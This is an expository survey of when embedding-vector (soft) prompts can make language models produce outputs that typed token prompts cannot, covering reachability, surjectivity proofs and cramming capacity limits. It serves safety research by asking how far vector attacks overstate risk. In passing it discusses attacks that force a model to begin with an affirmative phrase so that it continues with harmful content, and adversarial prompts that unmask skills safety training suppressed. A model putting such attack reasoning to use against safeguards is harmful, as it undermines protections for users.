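# Reaching language model behaviors through embedding vectors and through real tokens

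## Tokens, embeddings and reachable outputs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and all later computation runs on those vectors. Someone who has a copy of the model can therefore skip the text and feed in vectors directly, including vectors that don't correspond to any token. Vectors chosen for the purpose can make a model produce almost any output, even one that its developer trained it not to produce. Users of a chat website can only enter text, which is always converted to tokens.

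This difference matters for safety because a researcher can attack a model with vectors, while most people who might misuse it can only enter text. If a vector attack succeeds but no text could have the same effect, the attack overstates the danger from ordinary users. If some text would work just as well but nobody has found it yet, the attack is an early warning. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the two kinds of input are and what it means for an input to "reach" an output.

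### From text to probabilities

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the algorithm splits a large body of text into single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of tokens into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same tokens. Vocabularies have grown. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025), and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives 248,320 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

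The embedding matrix E has one row of d numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Row *i* is the embedding of token *i*. For Qwen3.5-4B, V is 248,320 and d is 2,560. To embed a prompt of m tokens, the model copies the m matching rows and stacks them into an m × d table. A series of layers then transforms this table. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it.

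After the last layer, the model takes the vector h at the final position and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, write this step as z = hH + c, where H and c are fixed weights. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

q_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all V tokens u.

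The model outputs these probabilities, and a separate decoding rule uses them to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the computation repeats until the rule picks a special stop token. Under greedy decoding, a prompt has exactly one output, so it either produces a given string or does not.

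### Token prompts and soft prompts

A token prompt consists only of vocabulary tokens. With V choices at each of m positions, there are V^m token prompts, and each corresponds to one table whose rows all come from E. A soft prompt is any table of numbers with m rows and d columns. For Qwen3.5-4B and a length of ten, there are about 9 × 10^53 token prompts, while a soft prompt has 25,600 numbers that an optimizer can adjust freely. Token prompts are isolated points in the continuous space of soft prompts. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taming AI Bots* that tokens "cannot move continuously" and that a mixture of two token vectors is generally not a valid token.

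Every token prompt is also a soft prompt, made of the corresponding rows of the embedding matrix E, so soft prompts of the same length can produce any output that token prompts can. It is unclear whether token prompts can produce every output that soft prompts can.

Soft prompts started as a way to adapt a model to a task by training few parameters. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept the weights of GPT-2 and the summarization model BART fixed and trained only a short run of vectors in front of the input, at every layer. The added vectors amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, and on turning data tables into sentences they did about as well as retraining the whole model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) simplified the method by training vectors only at the input layer, which is what "soft prompt" means here.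 For the largest version of Google's T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. For a model of that size, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. However, the learned vectors do not translate into words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes the tokens closest to them as gibberish, and replacing the vectors with those tokens loses the whole performance gain.

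Li and Liang call tuned input embeddings "strictly more expressive" than token prompts, but the inclusion above supports only "at least as expressive", because the extra vectors might lead only to outputs that tokens can also reach. When they trained the input layer alone, with ten vectors, it scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, compared with 69.7 for the full method on the same restaurant descriptions. They treat this result as an upper bound on what token prompts could achieve, but the bound is set by the best possible soft prompt, which training may not have found.

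### Token sequences that nobody can type

A person at a keyboard cannot enter all of the V^m token prompts. In GPT-2's tokenizer, token 400 is "th" and token 68 is "e". Together they spell "the", but the tokenizer encodes "the" as the single token 1169. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a token sequence canonical if decoding it into text and encoding that text again gives back the same sequence. Only canonical sequences can arrive through a text box, and their share of all token sequences shrinks exponentially as the permitted length grows.

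If a token sequence is not the one the tokenizer produces for its text, appending more tokens does not change that. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves this for BPE, Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) identifies individual vocabulary entries whose own text encodes to something else, so the merge rules never produce them from any input.

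Typeable prompts are thus a subset of token prompts, which are a subset of soft prompts. A search over token numbers can return an attack that succeeds when someone submits the numbers directly but fails when someone pastes the text. Discrete reachability, as used below, covers all token prompts, typeable or not.

### What it means to reach an output

Reachability comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, still recommend it as a tool for understanding generative models. Soatto and colleagues brought it to language models. They define the reachable set of a starting token as all the complete sentences that the model can generate from it by sampling. This definition alone excludes almost nothing, because softmax gives every token some probability. They therefore add a threshold θ. The θ-reachable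 set contains only sentences that the model generates with probability at least θ. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to generate it, with θ close to 1. They begin with a single token as the input and later extend this to a partial sentence and to turns in a conversation.

"Meaningful" here refers to sentences one could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that this restriction makes the results hard to use, because it rules out unusual inputs and outputs. The objection is strong for safety work, where an attacker has no reason to write sensible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues allow any token sequence up to a length k, place it before a fixed piece of text, and use greedy decoding. They exclude the trivial case in which the user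 writes the desired output into the text.

An output is reachable from a set of allowed prompts if at least one of them makes the model produce it under a stated decoding rule. Continuous reachability allows all soft prompts of a given length, while discrete reachability allows only those that correspond to real tokens. Whether an output is reachable can depend on the decoding rule. Suppose the model gives each token in a 20-token string a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding always produces the string. Sampling produces it with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it is θ-reachable for θ = 0.1 but not for θ = 0.5.

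The choice of target matters even more. Suppose the fixed text is "The cat sat on the" and the user can place up to ten tokens in front of it.

| Target | Example | When a prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | "piano" | "piano" is more probable than every other token |
| Exact string | "piano and played a slow waltz", then stop | each token ranks first in its turn, including the stop token |
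| Probability distribution | "piano" 50%, "mat" 30%, "roof" 20% | all V probabilities match |
| Broad behavior | any continuation that mentions a musical instrument | a chosen checker accepts the continuation |

A short remark about a musical cat may well be enough to produce the desired next token. A prompt that produces the exact string also produces the next token and the broad behavior, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the model could write "piano" and then discuss furniture. No prompt, soft or not, can produce exactly the distribution in the table, because its three probabilities sum to 100% and softmax gives every remaining token a probability above zero.

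The logits depend on the d numbers in h, so the distributions a model can output form a family of at most d dimensions. For Qwen3.5-4B, that is at most 2,560 dimensions inside a space of 248,319. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, applies to both soft prompts and token prompts. Within that family, token prompts of a fixed length m yield at most V^m distributions, whereas soft prompts yield infinitely many unless the model ignores its prompt, because the probabilities vary smoothly with the soft prompt. This difference may disappear if the target is just the next token, because there are only V possible tokens and token prompts might produce all of them.

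A sensible test of whether a prompt reaches a target distribution therefore measures how close the output distribution gets to it. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Even its soft prompts stayed far from some targets. For broad behaviors, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adds an error margin γ and a readout map, which turns an output into a measurement such as its length or a formality score. If γ is 0.05, for example, a formality of 0.33 would count as reached if some prompt gets within that margin of it.

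### Missing outputs and missed prompts

When vectors reach an output and a search over tokens does not, there are two possible explanations. The existence gap is the set of outputs that some soft prompt of length m produces but no token prompt of length m does. The search gap is the set of outputs that some token prompt produces and vector search reaches, but known token search methods fail to find. The definition specifies a length because an output that no ten-token prompt produces may be possible with twenty tokens.

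One working prompt proves that an output is reachable, which is why Bhargava and colleagues treat the prompts they found as a lower bound on the reachable set. A failed search does not prove that an output is unreachable, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for token prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given prompt. The given prompt is itself a perfect solution if the search allows prompts of its length, yet for some prompts the optimizer, a widely used method called greedy coordinate gradient, found nothing close. Vector searches may also miss solutions that exist, so the distributions that Wang and colleagues could not match may still be reachable.

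Testing every prompt would show which outputs real tokens can reach, but this is feasible only for very short prompts. Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary gives 248,320 prompts of one token and about 62 billion of two, and at ten tokens there are far too many to test. Random sampling has limited value too. Cheng and colleagues prove how many samples suffice to catch, with a chosen confidence, every type of outcome that occurs with probability at least p. For ten types of outcome, 95% confidence and p = 0.01, their formula gives 528 samples. But p refers to prompts drawn from a distribution the tester chose, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of prompt an attacker looks for, such as a string that turns up once in 10^40 draws.

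Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some token prompt makes a model give a target answer is NP-complete, even under greedy decoding and for a single question and answer, when the prompt's length may grow at most polynomially with the answer's. Checking a proposed prompt is easy because it only requires running the model. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time, for every model and every target, whether such a prompt exists. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, in a specially built transformer, so the result concerns the worst case, and a particular trained model may be much easier to search.

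Some limits would remain even with perfect search. Yu and colleagues also show that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with low error when all the questions must share a single token prompt of polynomial length. Their proof uses two questions whose outputs grow more alike as the shared prompt gets longer. An attacker who wants a single reply doesn't have to reuse a prompt and can write a new one for each question.

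## Proofs that a suitable input vector exists for any output vector

Soft prompts can vary continuously, so one can ask whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from some input vector. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the blocks of GPT-style transformers are surjective, whatever weights training produces. The output vectors here are those of the last block, before the model turns them into logits, so applying the theorem to text takes further steps.

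### The theorem and its proof

The sum x + 5 sin x never differs from x by more than 5. It is therefore at most 100 at x = 95 and at least 100 at x = 105, and because it is continuous, it must equal 100 somewhere in that range. The same argument works for any target, and for any continuous and bounded function in place of 5 sin x. Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. The function −x is continuous but unbounded, and adding it to x always gives zero. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is bounded but not continuous, and adding it to x skips the values between 0 and 1.

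A transformer layer has the same form. It computes x + f(LN(x)), where f is either attention or a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The added x is a residual connection, which carries the input past f unchanged. LN stands for layer normalization:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / (‖x − x̄‖/√d) + β

Here x̄ is the mean of the d coordinates, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, γ and β are trained vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Because of the division, the vector has length √d before γ and β act on it, however long x is, so LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of the origin. Engineers call this arrangement pre-LayerNorm, and most current language models use it or a close variant.

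The main theorem states that g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) is surjective for every continuous f. In more than one dimension, the proof can't rely on a graph crossing the target value, so it uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself.

1. LN(x) is bounded and f is continuous, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
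2. Pick any target y. Solving x + f(LN(x)) = y is the same as solving x = F(x), with F(x) = y − f(LN(x)).
3. The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some x* satisfies F(x*) = x*, which means that g(x*) = y.

The formula for LN divides by zero when all coordinates of x are equal. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Jiang and Haghtalab leave the constant out for simplicity, but the proof needs it because F must be continuous on the whole ball.

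For a sequence of n positions, the same proof works on one long vector with n × d coordinates. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from a single layer to the full stack of layers. For any n output vectors, there are n input vectors that produce them. The proof requires only that the normalization be continuous and bounded, so it also covers RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.

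The theorem holds regardless of how the model was trained. A network with random weights is also surjective, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the identity function, which returns its input, is too. The proof shows that the required input lies within a distance M of the target. If the target is much longer than M, the input is therefore almost the same as the target, and the residual connection contributes nearly all of the output.

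### Attention and MLPs on their own

Some weight settings trivially break surjectivity, such as all-zero weights, which make a layer always output zero. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for all weight settings except a set with zero volume, the network reaches every output except perhaps a set with zero volume. They argue that training is random enough that a trained model is very unlikely to end up with one of the excluded weight settings. The surjectivity theorem for Pre-LayerNorm layers holds for all weights. Attention alone and plain MLPs do not meet even the weaker "almost always" definition.

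An MLP with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x + λ₁) + λ₂. If every weight in the first row of W₂ is positive, the first output coordinate is never below the first entry of λ₂, so some output vectors have no matching input. The set of such weight settings has positive volume. The same argument applies to the smoother function GeLU, which also has a lowest value.

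In attention over two positions with inputs a₁ and a₂, the first output is Va₁, where V is a weight matrix, and the second is a weighted average of Va₁ and Va₂. For a positive volume of weight settings, the share of Va₂ in that average shrinks roughly like exp(−c‖a₂‖²) as a₂ grows, much faster than Va₂ grows. So if the first output is short, the second can't be very long, whatever a₂ is.

These failures may be rare in practice, since a positive volume can still be tiny. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each row of W₂ has 3,072 weights. If each weight were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a given row would be all positive with probability 2^−3072. The negative theorems show that attention and MLPs alone don't guarantee a suitable input vector for every output vector, but adding the residual connection does.

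### Reading a 2025 news sentence off GPT-2

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding x*. Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to search for suitable inputs to GPT-2, a 2019 model. In GPT-2, the output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones, so they could fit the input vectors one at a time. For position i, they started from the zero vector, kept the earlier vectors fixed, and took 200 steps to bring the last layer's output close to a target vector.

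Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that would make GPT-2 output 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, each 7 to 37 words long, and 25 strings of random vocabulary words. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token on one A100 processor. GPT-2 could not have seen the news sentences in training. They conclude that a model's ability to output a text is weak evidence that it trained on that text, especially when someone chose unusual inputs. This conclusion is fair for inputs like these, but a sentence that a model outputs in response to an ordinary typed question is much better evidence of training.

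The demonstration differs from normal text generation, in which GPT-2 receives each token it picks as its next input. Here, the optimizer fits a separate input vector of at least 768 numbers for each output token, and the sentence is read off all positions in a single pass. The input thus already contains the sentence in encoded form. Jiang and Haghtalab make a similar point about risk when they compare surjectivity to attacks that ask a model to repeat a text, since the attacker has to know the harmful text in advance.

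The theorem also assumes vectors of unlimited size and exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with finite precision, which limits how many outputs are possible.

### Forcing a chosen token

Jiang and Haghtalab also argue that an input can force a chosen token. Let b be the output of the last block and hᵢ the output vector of token i, so that the token's logit is b·hᵢ. By surjectivity, for any number λ, some input produces b = λhᵢ. If hᵢ·hᵢ is larger than hᵢ·hⱼ for every other token j, then the gap between token i's logit and every other logit grows without limit as λ increases, and token i's probability approaches 1.

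This argument omits a step in real GPT models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the formula for GPT-2, which applies a final layer normalization to b before computing the logits. After that normalization, b and 2b give the same logits, so increasing λ has no effect. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta note in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that virtually all widely used language models have such a final normalization. It places b on a sphere, which the output weights stretch into a high-dimensional ellipse on which all of the model's logits lie. The logits are therefore bounded, so no input can push a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

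Greedy decoding only requires that the token rank first, and this weaker claim still largely holds. Surjectivity still allows b to point in any direction, so an input can force token i whenever some point on the ellipse ranks it first. Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes. Their RMSNorm also adds no β. For these models, the condition on hᵢ is still sufficient, because one can choose b so that it points along hᵢ after multiplication by γ.

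The answer is less clear for GPT-2. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, and β gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty hᵢ·β that no input can change. A token with a large enough penalty might never rank first. Tokens that GPT-2 has produced under greedy decoding can evidently rank first, so only rare tokens remain in doubt.

A token can also be out of reach because of where its output vector lies. Suppose the vector of token D is the average of the vectors of A, B and C. For any hidden state (the vector that the logits are computed from), D's logit is then the average of the other three, so it can't exceed the largest of them. More generally, if there are no bias terms, a token can never be the most probable if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them all). This is another effect of the softmax bottleneck, which comes from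 having far fewer dimensions than tokens.

In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) check 150 public models for tokens that no hidden state can rank first. For each token, they first try its own output vector as the hidden state. If another token ranks first, they reflect the state across the boundary between the two tokens and try again, up to 2,500 times. For any token that remains, a linear program either finds a suitable state or proves that none exists.

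Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable tokens in the seven language models they checked, which included GPT-2 and BERT. The search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so a token's own vector was usually enough or nearly enough. This suggests that Jiang and Haghtalab's condition on hᵢ holds for most tokens. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, mostly single characters and rare word fragments. All seven language models are small by today's standards, but larger models have more dimensions, which should make unreachable tokens rarer. For a model with random weights and 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect none above about 30 dimensions.

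Their search allowed any hidden state with coordinates between −100 and 100, including many that GPT-2's final normalization rules out, so it doesn't show whether β makes some of GPT-2's tokens unreachable. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to identify such tokens from a model's outputs alone, so an outsider could run a similar check on a closed model. Neither soft prompts nor token prompts can reach a token that no hidden state can rank first, so such tokens don't contribute to the existence gap.

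When the target is an exact internal state, however, free input vectors can reach states that real tokens can't. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states to change its behavior. They prove that, almost surely, no token prompt produces exactly the same state as steering does. Token prompts yield only a countable set of isolated states. Free input vectors can reach all the steered states, because the layers below the steering point are surjective. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a text prompt could do the same. The warning is sound, but the proof doesn't rule out a text prompt that leads to the same words. Many different states lead to the same top-ranked token, so a prompt can produce the same text without matching the state.

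### When outputs become inputs

Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt attacks on models that generate text one token at a time. In an appendix, they prove a negative result about this setting (Theorem B.3). The attacker chooses n input vectors freely, and the model computes an output vector b₁ at the last position. It then takes b₁ itself as the next input and computes a second output vector, b₂. No transformer of this type can produce every pair (b₁, b₂).

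The reason is again the residual connection. Each block adds a bounded amount to the vector at each position, so every output vector lies within a constant C of the input vector at the same position. C depends on the weights but not on the input. The input at the second step is b₁, so b₂ must lie within C of b₁. If b₁ is zero, for example, b₂ can't be longer than C.

The limitation offers little reassurance about text, though they call it "arguably reassuring". A GPT model feeds back the embedding e of the token it picks, not b₁ itself, so the next output vector lies within C of e. This excludes long vectors, but the final normalization discards length anyway. If C is larger than the length of e, the permitted region includes vectors in every direction, and so potentially every next token. Theorem B.3 rules out pairs of vectors but does not determine which strings of tokens a soft prompt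 can produce.

The surjectivity theorem doesn't settle that question either, because it needs a free vector at every position, and a soft prompt supplies free vectors only before the model starts writing. For a particular trained model, the evidence has to come from experiments that optimize the prompt. Surjectivity does hold if a new free input arrives at every step. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a type of robot controller that receives an observation before each action, almost any sequence of actions has a matching sequence of observations, provided the observations can be arbitrary vectors.

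They also connect surjectivity to attacks that force a model to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", after which it tends to continue with content that the attacker did not know. Surjectivity can explain at most the opening phrase, because the harmful content that follows comes from ordinary generation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A soft prompt in front of fixed text

The bound C also matters when fixed text follows the soft prompt. If a soft prompt comes before "The cat sat on the", the last input is always the embedding of "the", and the output vector at that position always lies within C of that embedding. The map from soft prompts to output vectors is therefore not surjective, even for a single next token. This is usual in chat systems, which place fixed marker tokens after the user's message, so the soft prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

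Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, work out what this allows. Suppose a word in the fixed text gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If a soft prompt takes half of the attention, the two words get 30% and 20%, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. In general, a prompt vector s that takes a share α of the attention at some position changes the attention output there from t to

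(1 − α)t + αW_V s,

where W_V is a fixed weight matrix. The prompt scales down the original result and adds a vector whose direction doesn't depend on the text. With several prompt vectors, the mixture of added directions can vary with the text, but Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes it hardly does.

The formula also shows that the text's own contribution vanishes as α approaches 1. Yu and colleagues prove a related effect for token prompts. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token.

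Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on number sequences and tested what a prefix could make them do. They used prefix-tuning, which is at least as powerful as a soft prompt because its vectors can be chosen freely at every layer.

| Tasks in training | New task | Accuracy with a tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add one, add two | One of these four | 90–98% |
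| The same four | Sort ascending, then add one | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 1% |

Retraining all the weights raised accuracy on descending order to 85%. On the counting task, the prefix scored 0% in a four-layer model, while a small weight update with the same number of parameters reached 92%, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. Prefixes could select and combine skills that the model already had, but they didn't teach it new ones. Petrov and colleagues infer that when an adversarial prompt makes a model misbehave, the model already had the skill and safety training had only masked it.

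These were toy models, and the result about fixed attention ratios holds exactly only in the first layer. In later layers, the ratios can shift because the prompt has already changed the text's vectors. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more, but that prefixes still perform poorly. This is compatible with the formula, but it suggests that fixed attention is not the main reason prefixes fall short. Other work also supports the idea that some tasks require changes to the weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs datasets that no soft prompt can make a given one-layer transformer memorize. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence given to a Bayesian predictor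 and find targets that no such evidence can lead to.

Soft prompts can do much more in other models. Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a suitable soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Each prompt vector stores an input point and the function's value there. Attention then averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose points are closest to the query. This is possible because the mixture of added directions depends on the query. The mixture could also vary with the query with Petrov and colleagues' trained prefixes, but it hardly did.

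Better accuracy requires more prompt vectors, and longer ones. For a smooth enough function on a two-dimensional surface, the version with fixed input and output layers needs vectors about ten times as long when the prompt has a hundred times as many. Hsu and Lai's network doesn't normalize vectors before attention. A pre-LayerNorm model would rescale them first, so the vectors' original length wouldn't affect attention, and the construction doesn't carry over directly to GPT-style models.

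Petrov and colleagues also designed a transformer for which a single free vector can select any string of N tokens. Each of the vector's N coordinates encodes one token, and the model outputs the next of these tokens at each step. Feeding each output token back into the model therefore doesn't, in principle, prevent one vector from determining the whole string. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a single real token can select at most V different strings in any model, whereas the vector can select all V^N. But this transformer works as a lookup table, and nothing suggests that training would produce one like it.

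Petrov and colleagues also tested a real model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 tokens alone as the prompt produced 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single free input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, without exhausting the possibilities. Since 32,000 tokens can produce at most 32,000 outputs, at least 14,812 of these sequences are in the existence gap for one-token prompts. There are about a billion two-token prompts, and they might produce many of these sequences.

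## Counting how many outputs token prompts and vector prompts can select

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output, so token prompts of a given length can produce at most as many outputs as there are prompts of that length. Neither training nor better search can raise this limit. A similar count works for soft prompts because computers store numbers with limited precision. Comparing the two counts shows how large the existence gap must be when the target is an exact string.

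### The limit for token prompts

A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^m token prompts of length m and V^n strings of length n. Each prompt selects at most one such string, namely the first n tokens of its output. Token prompts therefore reach at most this share of the strings:

V^m / V^n = V^(m−n)

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its ten-token prompts can select fewer than 0.001% of all eleven-token strings and fewer than one in 10^51 twenty-token strings. Adding fixed text around the prompt doesn't raise these limits, because it adds no choices. Allowing shorter prompts increases the number of prompts by less than 0.001%.

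Sampling instead of decoding greedily changes the count little. For a given prompt, at most 1/θ strings of length n can have a probability of θ or more, because probabilities sum to one. With θ = 0.1, token prompts can reach up to ten times as many strings as under greedy decoding, a much smaller increase than one more prompt token would allow.

The limit applies to the number of outputs, not their length. A ten-token prompt can make a model recite a famous speech of several hundred tokens, but only a tiny share of strings that long can be produced by a prompt that short. The actual number of outputs may also be well below V^m, because different prompts often lead to the same text, as many of Petrov and colleagues' one-token prompts did in LLaMA-7B.

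Token prompts need at least about n tokens to reach most strings of length n. If the model copies reliably, a prompt close to this minimum is enough, because it can be a short instruction to repeat the string, followed by the string itself.

### The limit for soft prompts

If the numbers in a soft prompt had unlimited precision, there would be infinitely many soft prompts and counting would set no limit. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume finite precision and prove that soft prompts of m vectors can select at most this many outputs:

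(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

Here d is the number of coordinates in each vector, the radius r is the largest absolute value a coordinate can have, and the precision ε is the smallest difference that can affect the computation. At most 1 + 2r/ε values spaced ε apart fit between −r and r. A soft prompt has d × m coordinates, which gives the formula. Greedy decoding assigns one output to each combination of coordinate values.

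The critical output length is the point at which this number equals V^n, the number of strings. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond this length, some strings cannot be reached, and the largest possible share of reachable strings shrinks by a factor of V with each additional token. The surjectivity theorem is consistent with this finite count because it allows infinitely many input vectors, whereas a computer can represent only finitely many.

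Each position in a token prompt thus adds at most one token to the critical length, while each vector adds up to d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, Meyer and colleagues use d = 2,048, r = 41.06 and ε = 2^−10, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in 16-bit arithmetic. With these values, each vector adds up to about 1,970 tokens.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reaches almost the same figure by counting bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Choosing one of 128,256 tokens takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, so the vector can specify at most 1,931 tokens. This calculation does not require an estimate of r. Using 32 bits per number would double the limit.

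Meyer and colleagues estimated r from the model's final-layer vectors on random token prompts, although r in the formula should be the range of the input vectors, which an optimizer can make larger. This has little effect because r appears only inside a logarithm, so doubling it raises the coefficient for Llama-3.2-1B by about 6%.

### Testing the limit

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions with cramming, a procedure that Kuratov and colleagues introduced. Cramming keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input vectors by gradient descent until each token of a target string becomes the most probable one. This training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have picked others. Meyer and colleagues then let the model generate text on its own with greedy decoding and counted a success only if every token matched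 the target.

They tried one to five vectors on eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 20 target strings for each combination of vector count and target length. The targets were passages from old books or random tokens. For a given number of vectors, nearly all short targets succeeded, but the success rate fell steeply once the targets passed a certain length. The length at which half of them succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in this length on book passages and 99.5% on random tokens.

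The table compares the limit per vector with the measured growth on book passages. Both columns follow from the constants and ratios that Meyer and colleagues report.

| Model | Limit, tokens per vector | Measured, tokens per vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 510 | 45 | 11.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 840 | 90 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,230 | 290 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 |
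| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,970 | 140 | 14.3 |

They describe the limit as 5 to 10 times the measured value, but their ratios range from 7.8 to 20.4. Two refinements lower the ratios to between 4.6 and 10.8. The first replaces the single radius with a separate range for each coordinate. The second accounts for some tokens being easier to select than others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token ranks first in about 81% of the region where the final vectors lie, while most tokens rank first only in tiny parts of it.

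Using book passages also makes the comparison look more favorable than it should. The formula limits the share of all strings that a model can reach, and English prose is a tiny part of all strings. A model could reach every English passage of some length without coming near the limit. Random strings are the proper test, and the measured values were lower on those.

The steep drop in success is therefore only loosely related to the theorem, since it happens at lengths where the formula would still allow every string. This is partly because many vectors select the same text, whereas the limit allows each vector to select a different one. When Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors for the same text from different starting points, the resulting vectors pointed in very different directions. Reconstruction failed somewhere along every straight line they checked between two such vectors.

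Gradient descent also misses solutions, although Meyer and colleagues treat cramming as an exact test of whether a string is reachable. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) got single vectors to reproduce more tokens without changing the models. With an ordinary search, one vector reproduced an average of 335 tokens in SmolLM2-1.7B. When they confined the search to a 256-dimensional subspace, which they trained along with the vector, the average rose to 957. In Gemma-3-4B, a 32-dimensional subspace raised the average from 214 to 697.

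Successful runs on random strings are much stronger evidence. If one vector reproduces 10 of 20 randomly drawn strings, it can very likely reproduce more than a quarter of all the strings in the pool they came from. One-token prompts can reach at most V strings. With only a few random tokens per string, the pool is much larger than V, so nearly all the strings that the vector reaches must lie in the existence gap for one-token prompts.

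### Prompts of any length

Both limits grow with the length of the prompt. Meyer and colleagues also prove, under a stronger assumption, that the number of outputs stays finite over prompts of all lengths. They treat a prompt as a cloud of vectors with equal weights. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds measures how far the weight of the first must move to turn it into the second. They assume that all possible clouds can be divided into finitely many groups, each small in Wasserstein distance, such that prompts in the same group always give the same output.

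In a prompt of a million tokens, each token has a millionth of the weight, so replacing one barely moves the cloud and should rarely affect the output. This seems implausible for the last token, because the residual connection carries its vector to the output however long the prompt is.

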